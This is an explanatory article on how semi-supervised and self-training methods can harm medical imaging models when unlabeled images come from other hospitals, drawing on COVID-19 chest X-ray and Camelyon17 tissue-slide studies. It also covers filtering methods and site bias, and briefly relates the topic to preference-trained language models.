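# Semi-supervised failures in medical imaging and what they suggest about preference-trained language models

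## How models learn from unlabeled medical images

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small labeled set together with a larger unlabeled set. In medical imaging, experts provide the labels, such as a radiologist's diagnosis, a pathologist's reading of a tissue sample, or an outline drawn around a tumor. In most methods, the model also assigns its own labels, called pseudo-labels, to the remaining images and then trains on those too. Training a model on pseudo-labels from itself or an earlier version of itself is called self-training. Semi-supervised methods aim to outperform the labeled-only baseline, which is the same model trained on the labeled examples alone, and they often do. But when the unlabeled images come from another hospital, scanner or patient population, using them can make the model perform worse than that baseline.

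Hospitals have a strong reason to want semi-supervised learning, because they can collect images much more easily than they can label them. Routine care produces the images, and a query to the electronic records retrieves them, as Huang, Sidhom and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fix-A-Step*. Labeling them takes clinical staff with years of training, who may spend minutes on each image. Segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or tumor, takes even more work. CT and MRI scans are three-dimensional, so an expert has to trace the structure slice by slice (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Learning with Limited Annotations*, a survey of the field). Unlabeled images can therefore far outnumber labeled ones. For example, TMED-2, a public collection of heart ultrasound images, has 1,660 labeled training images and 353,500 unlabeled ones.

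### The objective, and one round of pseudo-labeling

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from their targets. Semi-supervised methods add two of them:

total loss = labeled loss + λ × unlabeled loss

The weight λ sets how much the unlabeled images count. When λ is zero, the formula describes the labeled-only baseline. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) use this objective in *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* to describe a wide range of methods, and note that the methods usually differ in their unlabeled loss.

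FixMatch, a method from Google, gives a clear example of how the unlabeled loss works. In the settings that Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) used in *FixMatch* for their smaller benchmarks, one round runs as follows:

1. Draw 64 labeled and 448 unlabeled images.
2. For each labeled image, compute the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. The average is the labeled loss.
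3. Make a slightly altered copy of each unlabeled image, for instance by shifting it a little, and let the model assign a probability to every class.
4. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, take that class as the pseudo-label. Otherwise the image adds nothing to the loss in this round.
5. Make a heavily distorted copy of each image that passed, and compute the cross-entropy between the model's prediction for that copy and the pseudo-label.
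6. Add up these values, divide by 448 (skipped images included), multiply by λ, which is 1 here, and add the labeled loss. Then adjust the model's weights once to lower the total.

Suppose the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.97 when a chest X-ray is slightly altered and 0.60 when the same X-ray is distorted. The 0.97 passes the threshold, so the image adds −ln 0.60, or about 0.51, to the loss, and the update raises the 0.60. An X-ray whose highest probability is 0.80 in its slightly altered form is left out of the loss.

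None of these steps checks whether the patient had pneumonia. The threshold tests the model's confidence, and a confident prediction can be wrong. If the patient was healthy, the update makes the model more certain of a mistake. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, call this hazard confirmation bias, and Jiao and colleagues warn that a model overfitted to a small labeled set can quickly amplify its errors.

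Because the loss is divided by the full 448, the unlabeled loss is small early in training, when few images pass, and grows as the model becomes more confident. Sohn and colleagues regard this as a useful curriculum that requires no extra work, which it is as long as accuracy grows along with confidence.

### When the pseudo-labels change

Five algorithms recur in the medical studies, and the most important difference between them is when they compute pseudo-labels. The oldest is Pseudo-Label, and *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) treats most later techniques as improvements on it. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) labels every unlabeled image with its most probable class and recomputes that label at every weight update. Later implementations usually add a confidence threshold, but Lee didn't use one. Instead, Lee kept λ, the weight on the unlabeled loss, at zero for the first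 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and then raised it steadily until epoch 600, so that the model's poor early guesses did little damage. With 600 labeled images of handwritten digits, the method lowered the error rate from 8.57% to 5.03%.

FixMatch also refreshes its pseudo-labels at every update, as does *MixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), which has no threshold and uses softer targets. MixMatch averages the model's predictions over two altered copies of an image, then "sharpens" the average by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, which turns 0.60 and 0.40 into roughly 0.69 and 0.31. It then blends pairs of images, both labeled and unlabeled, along with their labels. Its unlabeled loss is squared error, which has an upper limit and so limits the harm a single wrong guess can do.

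Mean Teacher trains one copy of a network, the student, to match targets supplied by a second copy, the teacher. After every step, the teacher's weights become 0.999 times their old value plus 0.001 times the student's current weights (0.99 and 0.01 early in training). The targets therefore change slowly and reflect roughly the last thousand versions of the student. Each target is a full set of probabilities, so it is a pseudo-label in a looser sense than Lee's.

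Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, use a slower method, which first trains a teacher fully on the labeled images. The teacher labels the unlabeled images once, and those pseudo-labels stay fixed while a student of equal or larger size trains on them, with distortions and other noise to make the task harder. The student then becomes the next teacher. After three rounds with 300 million unlabeled photos, accuracy on ImageNet reached 88.4%, and they attribute 2.9 points of the gain to the method. They also discarded images with confidence of 0.3 or less and balanced the number of images per class. Balancing suits ImageNet, whose labeled classes are about equally common, but in a hospital where one patient in fifty has the disease, it would teach the model that the disease is more common than it is.

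Xie and colleagues argue that the slow schedule is better because a model produces bad labels early in training. But under this schedule, a wrong pseudo-label persists through an entire student run. A method that relabels at every update can drop a mistake at the next step, but it can also entrench the mistake within a few hundred steps. The argument alone doesn't show which schedule is safer on hospital data.

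### Two neighboring approaches

Self-supervised pretraining also uses unlabeled images. The model first learns from a task built from the images themselves, such as recognizing that two distorted pictures come from the same original, and then trains on the expert labels. The objective above reduces to the unlabeled loss in the first phase and the labeled loss in the second. The model cannot learn from its own diagnostic errors, because it makes no diagnoses until it trains on the expert labels.

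Unlabeled medical images can lower a model's accuracy, including when they are used for pretraining. Huang and colleagues tested six semi-supervised and seven self-supervised methods on medical images, comparing each with the best of three labeled-only methods on balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers averaged over classes. Every method had the same computing time for tuning on a given dataset. MixMatch gained 12.4 points on colorectal tissue, 3.7 on kidney cells and 5.7 on retinal photographs, but lost 0.2 on the TMED-2 heart images. Pseudo-Label gained 0.6 points on colorectal tissue and lost between 1.4 and 4.4 on the other three datasets. On TMED-2, all seven self-supervised methods scored below the labeled-only reference, by 1.9 to 18.8 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that the poor results on TMED-2 may be due to its unlabeled images, which include views of the heart outside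 the four labeled classes. The study was not designed to test mismatched data, so the losses arose under fairly ordinary conditions.

Developers can also use unlabeled images to adapt a model to a new site. For example, a developer may have labeled scans from hospitals A, B and C, but only unlabeled scans from hospital D, and want the model to work at D. Textbook semi-supervised learning instead assumes that all the images, including those the model will meet later, come from one source. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tested self-training and self-supervised pretraining for adaptation, along with methods that penalize the model for internal features that reveal which site an image came from. The same algorithm can thus serve either goal, so knowing where the labeled, unlabeled and test images came from is more useful for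 judging the risk than knowing the algorithm's name. Sagawa and colleagues stress that without labels from the new site, developers cannot use that site's data to choose their settings. Developers also cannot check directly whether the adaptation helped.

### What has to be true for unlabeled images to help

Unlabeled images carry no diagnoses, so they can help only if the distribution of images is related to the diagnoses. The usual form of this idea is the cluster assumption, under which similar images tend to have the same label and form dense groups, and the boundary between classes should run through the sparse region between groups. If each scan is a point, with healthy scans in one cloud and diseased scans in another, a few labels are enough to identify each cloud, and thousands of unlabeled points show where the gap is.

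Semi-supervised learning, as usually defined, also assumes that labeled and unlabeled images come from the same distribution. If a second hospital's scanner produces darker images, the widest gap in the data may lie between the two hospitals' images, and a boundary drawn there would separate images by scanner instead of by disease.

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, argue that semi-supervised learning for segmentation is in theory futile. Annotators draw outlines by looking at the image, so, they argue, a model can't learn how annotators turn images into outlines from the distribution of images alone. A biopsy result, by contrast, reflects a disease that also shapes the image, so the distribution of images can carry information about the result. Castro et al. allow that unlabeled images may still make an imperfect segmentation model more stable,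 and they call for experiments. Their argument gives reason to expect smaller gains in segmentation, but doesn't rule gains out.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. Castro and colleagues distinguish five kinds in medical imaging.

| Kind of shift | What differs | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
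| Population | The patients' anatomy, through age, sex, ancestry or habits | One hospital's brain scans come mostly from older patients |
| Acquisition | How the equipment renders the same anatomy | A research center uses a 3-tesla MRI scanner, a clinic a 1.5-tesla one |
| Prevalence | How common each class is | A referral hospital sees far more cancers than a screening clinic |
| Manifestation | How the same disease shows itself in the body | One hospital receives its patients at a later stage of the disease |
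| Annotation | Which label the same image receives | Two centers use different grading scales |

Covariate shift is a broader machine learning term for a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between image and label intact. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, protocols and patient populations as its common causes in medicine. The distinctions between shifts matter because the remedies differ. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), simply recalibrating the model's outputs can often correct for a change in prevalence, but only if nothing else has changed, and corrections for a new scanner fail when the change is in prevalence instead. The two changes can alter the model's outputs in similar ways, which makes them hard to tell apart. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for annotation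 shift except recalibrating the labels or relabeling some images.

Real datasets usually differ from each other in several ways. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) describes skin images from clinics in the United States that differ from those from Australia and New Zealand in equipment, demographics, disease prevalence and season.

These definitions mostly compare training data with the data a model is given later. In semi-supervised learning, a shift can also occur between the labeled and unlabeled training images, and it can make the pseudo-labels less accurate before anyone tests the model.

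### An early warning from ordinary photographs

In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) deliberately mismatched the classes of labeled and unlabeled images. They used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. With 4,000 labels and unlabeled images from the same ten classes, every method had a lower error (13.13% to 17.78%) than a carefully tuned baseline trained only on labeled images (20.26%). They then trained models to tell six kinds of animal apart, with 400 labels for each, and drew the unlabeled images from four classes, varying how many of the four were among the six animals. As the overlap shrank, several methods did worse than the labeled-only baseline. The unlabeled loss trains a model to make confident or consistent predictions even for a photograph of a truck, which belongs to none of the six animal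 classes.

The team did not retune its settings for the mismatched data and noted that retuning might narrow the gap, but the pattern has held up in later work. In a similar test in *RealMix* (2019), MixMatch and Mean Teacher beat the baseline when the mismatch was limited and fell far below it when three quarters or all of the unlabeled images came from foreign classes. In the *Fix-A-Step* experiments, Huang and colleagues found that MixMatch lost its advantage once the mismatch passed 25%. MixMatch also did better with the foreign images left in than with all of them removed, so it isn't clear that filtering would solve the problem.

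Preference training teaches a language model to produce responses that people, or models standing in for them, prefer in comparisons. Like semi-supervised learning, it uses a model to do some of the judging so that a limited number of human judgments can cover much more material. Medical images are useful for studying what can go wrong with this approach because an expert can usually go back to the scan and establish the right answer.

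## COVID-19 chest X-rays: unlabeled images from another country

In the tests on ordinary photographs, the harmful unlabeled images showed things outside the labeled classes, such as trucks among animals. A hospital is more likely to add images of the same kind that were taken somewhere else. *Dealing with Distribution Mismatch in Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Covid-19 Detection* (Calderon-Ramirez, Yang and colleagues, 2021) simulates a clinic early in the pandemic that has a few labeled chest X-rays of its own and borrows unlabeled ones from elsewhere. Accuracy ranged from somewhat above the labeled-only baseline to chance level, depending on where the borrowed X-rays came from.

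### Accuracy with different unlabeled images

The model had to tell X-rays of COVID-19 patients from X-rays with no disease. The labeled set had 20 or 40 images. Its positives came from a public collection of 105 COVID-19 X-rays that Joseph Cohen and colleagues had gathered from journals and radiology websites, and its negatives came from a hospital network in Indiana. The team added 90 unlabeled images and trained with MixMatch, raising probabilities to the fourth power instead of squaring them as described earlier. This sharpens 0.60 and 0.40 to about 0.84 and 0.16. The test set had 62 images, half positive, from the same two sources as the labeled set. The team ran each configuration ten times with new random splits, on both DenseNet and the older, shallower AlexNet.

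| Unlabeled images | DenseNet, 40 labels | DenseNet, 20 labels | AlexNet, 40 labels | AlexNet, 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labeled-only baseline) | 0.851 | 0.803 | 0.785 | 0.809 |
| Matched: Indiana negatives and COVID-19 positives | 0.891 | 0.875 | 0.782 | 0.750 |
| ChestX-ray8 (United States) | 0.825 | 0.795 | 0.720 | 0.710 |
| Chinese children | 0.735 | 0.722 | 0.648 | 0.659 |
| Costa Rican clinic | 0.493 | 0.511 | 0.501 | 0.500 |

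With DenseNet and 40 labels, the baseline got about 53 of the 62 test images right. Adding matched unlabeled images raised that to 55. Adding ChestX-ray8 images instead lowered it to 51, Chinese images to 46, and Costa Rican images to 31. The three outside sources ranked in the same order in all four columns. Matched images helped less consistently. AlexNet gained nothing from them with 40 labels and lost about six points with 20.

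On a balanced test, a model that gives every image the same answer scores exactly 0.5. AlexNet with 40 labels and Costa Rican images averaged 0.501, with a standard deviation of 0.001 over the ten runs. Random guessing on 62 images would give a standard deviation of about 0.06. The models had almost certainly collapsed, meaning they no longer distinguished between images.

The Costa Rican images had done worst in preliminary tests, so the team also used them to contaminate the other sources. With DenseNet and 40 labels, replacing 35% of the ChestX-ray8 images with Costa Rican ones cut accuracy from 0.825 to 0.579, and replacing 65% cut it to 0.500. For the Chinese images, the same replacements cut accuracy from 0.735 to 0.588 and 0.498. AlexNet was more accurate on some of the 35% mixtures, reaching 0.711 with ChestX-ray8 and 0.701 with the Chinese images, but at 65% its accuracy also fell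 close to chance.

### Filtering by confidence and by distance

Calderon-Ramirez and colleagues then tried to remove the harmful images before training. Each of their four filters scored every unlabeled image and discarded the worst-scoring ones. The team set each filter to discard as many images as there were Costa Rican images in the mixture, a number a real clinic would not know.

Two of the filters relied on the model's confidence. The softmax filter discards images whose most likely class has a low probability, much as FixMatch skips images below its 0.95 threshold. Monte Carlo dropout runs each image through the network several times, with random parts switched off, and discards the images whose predictions vary most.

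The other two filters measured how closely an unlabeled image resembled images from the target clinic, without using a diagnosis. A network pretrained on ordinary photographs turned each X-ray into a list of up to 1,024 numbers, called features. The histogram filter recorded how often each feature took each value in the target images. It then scored each unlabeled image by summing −ln p over all the features, where p is the estimated frequency of the image's value for that feature, so images with many rare values scored high. This treats the features as independent.

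The Mahalanobis filter allows for features that vary together. Its score is

H(x) = (h̄ − h)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h̄ − h)

where h is the feature list of the unlabeled image x, h̄ is the average list for the target images, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which holds the spread of each feature and the way features rise and fall together. In words, the score is the squared distance from the average target image, with differences counting for less in directions where the target images themselves vary a lot. With a single feature that averages 10 and has a standard deviation of 2, an image with a value of 16 scores (6/2)² = 9. If the standard deviation were 6, the same image would score only 1.

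These are the accuracies for DenseNet with 40 labels, where the labeled-only baseline was 0.851:

| Unlabeled mixture | No filter | Softmax | Monte Carlo dropout | Histograms | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray8, 35% Costa Rican | 0.579 | 0.543 | 0.537 | 0.717 | 0.811 |
| ChestX-ray8, 65% Costa Rican | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.691 | 0.769 |
| Chinese, 35% Costa Rican | 0.588 | 0.517 | 0.501 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
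| Chinese, 65% Costa Rican | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.500 | 0.794 | 0.795 |
| Indiana negatives, 35% Costa Rican | 0.504 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.737 | 0.762 |
| Indiana negatives, 65% Costa Rican | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.758 | 0.729 |

The two confidence filters left accuracy near chance, while the two distance filters restored much of the lost accuracy. All four discarded the same number of images, so discarding images can't by itself explain the recovery. Calderon-Ramirez and colleagues attribute the confidence filters' failure to overconfidence, because a network can assign a high probability to an image unlike any it has learned from. The same problem could affect other methods that use confidence thresholds, although the study did not test FixMatch.

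Even so, neither distance filter restored accuracy to the labeled-only baseline in any of the 24 combinations of mixture, network and label count. A clinic would have done better to leave out all the unlabeled images. The distance filters also used 142 images from the target source, several times the size of the labeled set. With fewer images than features, Σ has no inverse, so any implementation of the formula needs an approximation.

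Distance may be more useful as a check before training. The team measured the distance of each whole unlabeled set from the labeled one. It was about 1 for ChestX-ray8, 2 for the Chinese images and 31 for the Costa Rican ones, and accuracy fell in the same order. Across nine unlabeled sets, the correlation between distance and accuracy was between −0.66 and −0.80. But seven of the nine contained Costa Rican images, so the correlation mostly reflects one unusual source. The check is also quick. In the journal version, Calderon-Ramirez, Yang and colleagues (2022) report that the Mahalanobis filter took about 65 seconds, compared with more than 1,000 for either confidence filter.

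Benavides-Mata and Calderon-Ramirez (2022), in *Improving Semi-supervised Deep Learning by using Automatic Thresholding*, dealt with the unknown amount of contamination by letting two standard procedures choose the cutoff from the Mahalanobis scores. Otsu's method picks the cutoff that makes the two groups differ most, and k-means sorts the scores into clusters around their averages. With AlexNet, 20 labels and ChestX-ray8 images that were 40% Costa Rican, filtering raised accuracy from 0.620 to 0.685 with Otsu's method and 0.688 with k-means. At 80% Costa Rican, neither procedure helped. When the unlabeled set was 80% Indiana images and needed little cleaning, filtering lowered accuracy from 0.673 to 0.627 with Otsu's method and 0.640 with k-means. Benavides-Mata and Calderon-Ramirez recommend the method only for sets without heavy contamination, and the heart-scan experiments described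 below give further reason to doubt that filtering is enough.

### Possible causes of the collapse

The matched unlabeled set contained COVID-19 positives, and all the others contained only negatives, so replacing it with Costa Rican images changed the prevalence of the disease as well as the source. But missing positives alone do not explain the collapse. ChestX-ray8 also had no positives, and DenseNet lost less than three points with it. In a more direct control from the 2022 follow-up, unlabeled negatives from Indiana, the same source as the labeled negatives, gave an accuracy of 0.687, compared with 0.672 for the labeled-only baseline and 0.585 with Costa Rican images.

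The most visible difference in the Costa Rican images is a black frame around the picture. The frame is an obvious possible cause of the harm, but neither study compared the same images with and without it, and the clinic's equipment and patients differed too. The Costa Rican set was also chosen as a worst case, so we can't use the results to estimate how much harm to expect from a typical foreign hospital.

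The collapse could have started with the labeled data. All the positives came from a mixed online collection and all the negatives from one Indiana hospital network, so a model could separate them by learning what Indiana X-rays look like. It might then give a framed image from Costa Rica a positive pseudo-label because it doesn't look like the Indiana ones, and training would reinforce the error. This is a guess, because the published results include accuracies but no pseudo-labels.

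The follow-up, in which the researchers cropped the letters out of the COVID-19 X-rays, offers some indirect support for this. With the same network and number of labels, the labeled-only baseline scored 0.672, compared with 0.809 in the original study. The test sets and other details also changed, but one would expect a drop like this if the earlier model had relied partly on the lettering.

Another result in the follow-up is harder to reconcile with the idea that the Costa Rican images were simply bad. When Benavides-Mata and Calderon-Ramirez took the labeled negatives from the Chinese collection instead of the Indiana one, the labeled-only baseline was 0.655. Adding unlabeled Chinese images raised it to 0.980, and adding the Costa Rican images, which had been so harmful before, raised it to 0.965. A study from Lombardy, *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*,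 points out that the Chinese images show children aged one to five, and warns that pairing them with adult COVID-19 patients can distort a model's measured performance. A model could score 98% on such a test by telling children from adults. The Costa Rican images helped or harmed depending on which two groups the model had to separate, and it is not clear in either case that those groups were "sick" and "healthy."

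The test set has only 62 images, which matters more for the small differences than for the main result. The Costa Rican result differs from the baseline by about 22 images, far too many to be chance. The ChestX-ray8 result differs from it by fewer than two, so "little harm" is a safer description than a loss of 2.6 points.

It is also uncertain which dataset Calderon-Ramirez and colleagues used under the name "ChestX-ray8". That name belongs to a dataset from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, but they describe theirs as 224,316 images of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital and cite the paper that introduced CheXpert, a different dataset. Both are large American datasets, so the mix-up hardly affects the argument, but anyone trying to repeat the experiment would need to know which one was used.

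### Recognizing the hospital instead of the disease

Before COVID-19, researchers already suspected that X-ray models trained with ordinary supervision, where every image has a label, might learn the source of an image. A model has site bias when it relies on features that reveal where an example came from and that predict the label only in the training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied site bias with 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Indiana network. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

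Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The same model scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score was higher than either hospital's separate score because knowing which hospital an image came from helped predict pneumonia. More than nine in ten pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten images without pneumonia came from the NIH. Ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

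A network could easily obtain that information. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right were among the strongest cues. Removing them would not have solved the problem, because the network could identify the source of an NIH image with at least 95% certainty from most individual regions of the image. Within Mount Sinai, a network perfectly separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The researchers later discovered that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that one stored its images with the colors inverted.

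To test whether a pneumonia model would exploit such cues, Zech and colleagues built training groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept overall pneumonia prevalence at 5%. When prevalence was the same at both hospitals, the model's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. This is the strongest evidence in the study because the researchers deliberately changed the link between hospital and disease. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, but the contrast is large.

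COVID-19 datasets often tied source to disease even more tightly, with positives from one place and negatives from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that several published detectors relied on such confounding features instead of signs of disease. Text markers were one example, according to the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school at the University of Washington. The detectors looked accurate but failed at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues add that even a good result at a new hospital doesn't prove sound reasoning, because the same shortcut may happen to work there. The damage to patients was probably small. In ITN, a medical imaging magazine, DeGrave called clinical use of these models "rare or nonexistent," although at least one had reached several hospitals for unclear purposes.

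### Hospital information in current models

Many developers now add a small classifier to a foundation model, a large network that someone else has pretrained on a broad collection of images. The features these models produce still contain information about an image's source. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, trained simple linear classifiers on the features that 18 public models produce for chest X-rays. On average, the classifiers identified the scanner's manufacturer from 15 options 85.7% of the time and the institution from 37 options 46.6% of the time. Always picking the most common answer would have been correct 31.9% and 20.3% of the time, respectively.

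Tissue images show the same tendency. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined which images ten models placed close together. Nine of the ten grouped images more by medical center than by type of cancer.

A model may encode which hospital an image came from without using that information to make a diagnosis, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) stresses. The information may already be in the pixels. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that classifiers can recover the site of a brain scan from a network that has not been pretrained. To show that a model relies on the site, researchers need an experiment like the one by Zech and colleagues, in which the link between site and disease changes and they check how the predictions change. Removing all trace of the site can also backfire, because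 hospitals differ in how sick their patients are as well as in their scanners.

The same caution applies to the distance filters. They measure resemblance using features from a pretrained network, which reflect the scanner and hospital as well as the anatomy. These filters can catch images with a black frame, but they may also discard useful images of a rare disease because they came from an unfamiliar machine, while keeping familiar-looking images to which the model gives the wrong pseudo-label.

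## Tumor detection across five hospitals: the same data helped and harmed

The COVID-19 study tested its models on 62 X-rays, and its most harmful unlabeled images came from clinics unrelated to the test. Camelyon17, a public collection of tissue slides from five Dutch hospitals, has a test set of 85,054 images. Its conditions are also more favorable, because the unlabeled images come from the same hospital as the test images. Sagawa and colleagues gave six methods the same 600,030 unlabeled images. Two made the model more accurate at that hospital than the labeled-only baseline, and four made it less accurate.

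### The hospitals and their slides

The slides show lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, and the task is to find tumor tissue that has spread there. Pathologists outlined the tumors on ten slides from each hospital. The benchmark consists of 96 × 96 pixel patches cut from these slides, and a patch is labeled "tumor" if its central 32 × 32 pixels contain any outlined tumor. Laboratories stain tissue to make its structures visible under a microscope, and differences in staining make the slides' colors vary between hospitals. The scanners and patients also differ.

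| Hospitals | Role | Labeled patches | Unlabeled patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Training, plus an in-house test | 302,436 and 33,560 | 1,799,247 |
| 4 | Choosing settings | 34,904 | 600,030 |
| 5 | Final test | 85,054 | 600,030 |

The experiments used only the unlabeled patches from hospital 5. *WILDS* (2020), which introduced this version of the dataset, uses that hospital for the final test because its patches looked the most distinct. Models trained only on labeled data tend to do much worse at hospitals outside their training set. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), one such model scored 96.6% on test data from its training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two other hospitals.

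The unlabeled patches come from 90 other slides at hospital 5, so they share no slides with the test set. The designers balanced the labeled patches so that half contain tumor, but they drew the unlabeled patches at random. Sagawa and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the unlabeled patches are normal.

The team tried ten random combinations of settings for each method and kept the one that did best on the labeled patches from hospital 4. They also used hospital 4 to decide when to stop training, since a real developer would have no labels from hospital 5. The methods that used unlabeled data received about twice as much computing time as the baseline.

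### Accuracy at home and at the new hospital

Three of the six methods are the self-training methods described earlier: Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student. Two others, CORAL and DANN, train the network to produce similar internal features for labeled and unlabeled patches. CORAL penalizes differences in the features' averages and covariances. DANN trains a second network to distinguish labeled patches from unlabeled ones, and trains the main network to make that difficult. The sixth, SwAV, is a self-supervised pretraining method in which the network learns to assign distorted copies of the same patch to the same cluster.

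The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over repeated training runs in parentheses.

| Method | Hospital 5 | Hospitals 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| SwAV pretraining | 91.4 (2.0) | 92.3 (0.4) |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 (1.7) | 93.2 (0.5) |
| Labels only, with distortions (baseline) | 82.0 (7.4) | 90.6 (1.2) |
| CORAL | 77.9 (6.6) | 90.4 (0.9) |
| FixMatch | 71.0 (4.9) | 91.3 (1.1) |
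| Labels only, no distortions | 70.8 (7.2) | 85.8 (1.9) |
| DANN | 68.4 (9.2) | 86.9 (2.2) |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 (8.2) | 91.3 (1.3) |

Out of 1,000 test patches at hospital 5, the baseline classified 820 correctly, Pseudo-Label 677 and SwAV 914. The baseline was trained on randomly distorted images, including color changes that imitate differences in staining. These distortions raised its accuracy by 11.2 percentage points without using any images from hospital 5. Pseudo-Label used the same distortions but was still less accurate than the baseline trained without them.

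A developer who tested only at the training hospitals would have missed the harm, because Pseudo-Label and FixMatch both scored 91.3% there, slightly above the baseline's 90.6%. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) points out that the test patches from these hospitals come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. This makes the in-house test easier, since the model has already trained on each slide's staining and on neighboring pieces of the same tissue.

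Accuracy at hospital 5 varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. Each experiment ran between three and ten times, depending on the dataset. With three runs, the 14.3-point gap between the baseline and Pseudo-Label would be a little over twice its standard error, and with ten runs about four times. The same is true of FixMatch's loss of 11 points and SwAV's gain of 9.4, so all three differences are probably real. CORAL's loss of 4.1 points could easily be chance. Noisy Student's gain of 4.7 points is also uncertain, but its results varied much less than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 1.7 against 7.4. This smaller variation matters to a hospital because it will normally install a single trained model.

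This spread also means that comparing one run of each method could mislead. If the results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Pseudo-Label run would beat a randomly chosen baseline run about one time in ten. All the runs used the same ten test slides from one hospital, so the standard deviations don't measure how results would vary at a sixth hospital.

### Refreshed and frozen pseudo-labels

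FixMatch and Noisy Student both use pseudo-labels and heavy distortions, yet FixMatch lost 11 points and Noisy Student gained almost five. Sagawa and colleagues point to the timing of the pseudo-labels. FixMatch refreshes them at every update, while Noisy Student keeps them fixed as a student trains. The team trained two students, one after the other.

The networks began with random weights, so FixMatch's first pseudo-labels came from a network that had learned almost nothing about tissue. Noisy Student's first teachers were fully trained baseline models, which averaged 82% on the test patches from hospital 5. This difference fits the argument for slow updates that Xie and colleagues made when they introduced Noisy Student.

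The usual safeguards against bad early labels did not prevent the harm. Pseudo-Label gradually raised the weight on its unlabeled loss over the first 40% of training. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch also ignored patches below a confidence threshold, which the team tuned between 0.7 and 0.95, while Noisy Student trained on every patch. As with the COVID-19 filters, the model's confidence did not reliably indicate which unlabeled images were safe to use.

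The same ordering appears in a second dataset, where the task was to identify the use of a building or piece of land from satellite images. The baseline's accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world was 34.8%. Noisy Student raised it to 37.8%, while Pseudo-Label lowered it to 33.7% and FixMatch to 32.1%.

Refreshed pseudo-labels do not always do worse, however. To check their code, Sagawa and colleagues also trained models on photographs of objects and adapted them to sketches of the same kinds of object. FixMatch reached 50.2% on the sketches, compared with 35.9% for the baseline and 39.7% for Noisy Student. Either of two advantages could explain this result. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, so its early pseudo-labels were presumably more accurate, and the team chose the settings using labeled sketches, which a hospital adapting a model to a new site wouldn't have.

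Besides timing, the methods that helped differed from those that harmed in how they used batch normalization, which rescales each internal feature according to its average and spread in the current batch. CORAL, DANN and Pseudo-Label normalized labeled and unlabeled patches together, and FixMatch normalized the labeled patches together with the heavily distorted unlabeled ones. Noisy Student and SwAV processed labeled and unlabeled patches separately. All four methods that mixed the two did worse than the baseline, and both methods that kept them separate did better. FixMatch mixed them in the sketch experiment too, so mixing can't always be harmful, but it may be when the two sets have very different colors and very different shares of tumor.

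Those different shares suggest another explanation. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) points out that the unlabeled patches from hospital 5 are mostly normal, while the test patches are balanced. This is a particular problem for CORAL and DANN, which train a network to make labeled and unlabeled features look alike. If half the labeled patches contain tumor and only 5% of the unlabeled ones do, the network can do this only by blurring the difference between tumor and normal tissue.

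The skew also makes tumor pseudo-labels unreliable. Suppose a teacher correctly classifies 82% of the patches in each class. Given 950 normal and 50 tumor patches without labels, it would label 41 of the tumor patches and 171 of the normal ones as tumor, so about four in five of its tumor labels would be false. But Noisy Student used the same unlabeled patches and improved, so the skew alone can't explain why FixMatch and Pseudo-Label failed.

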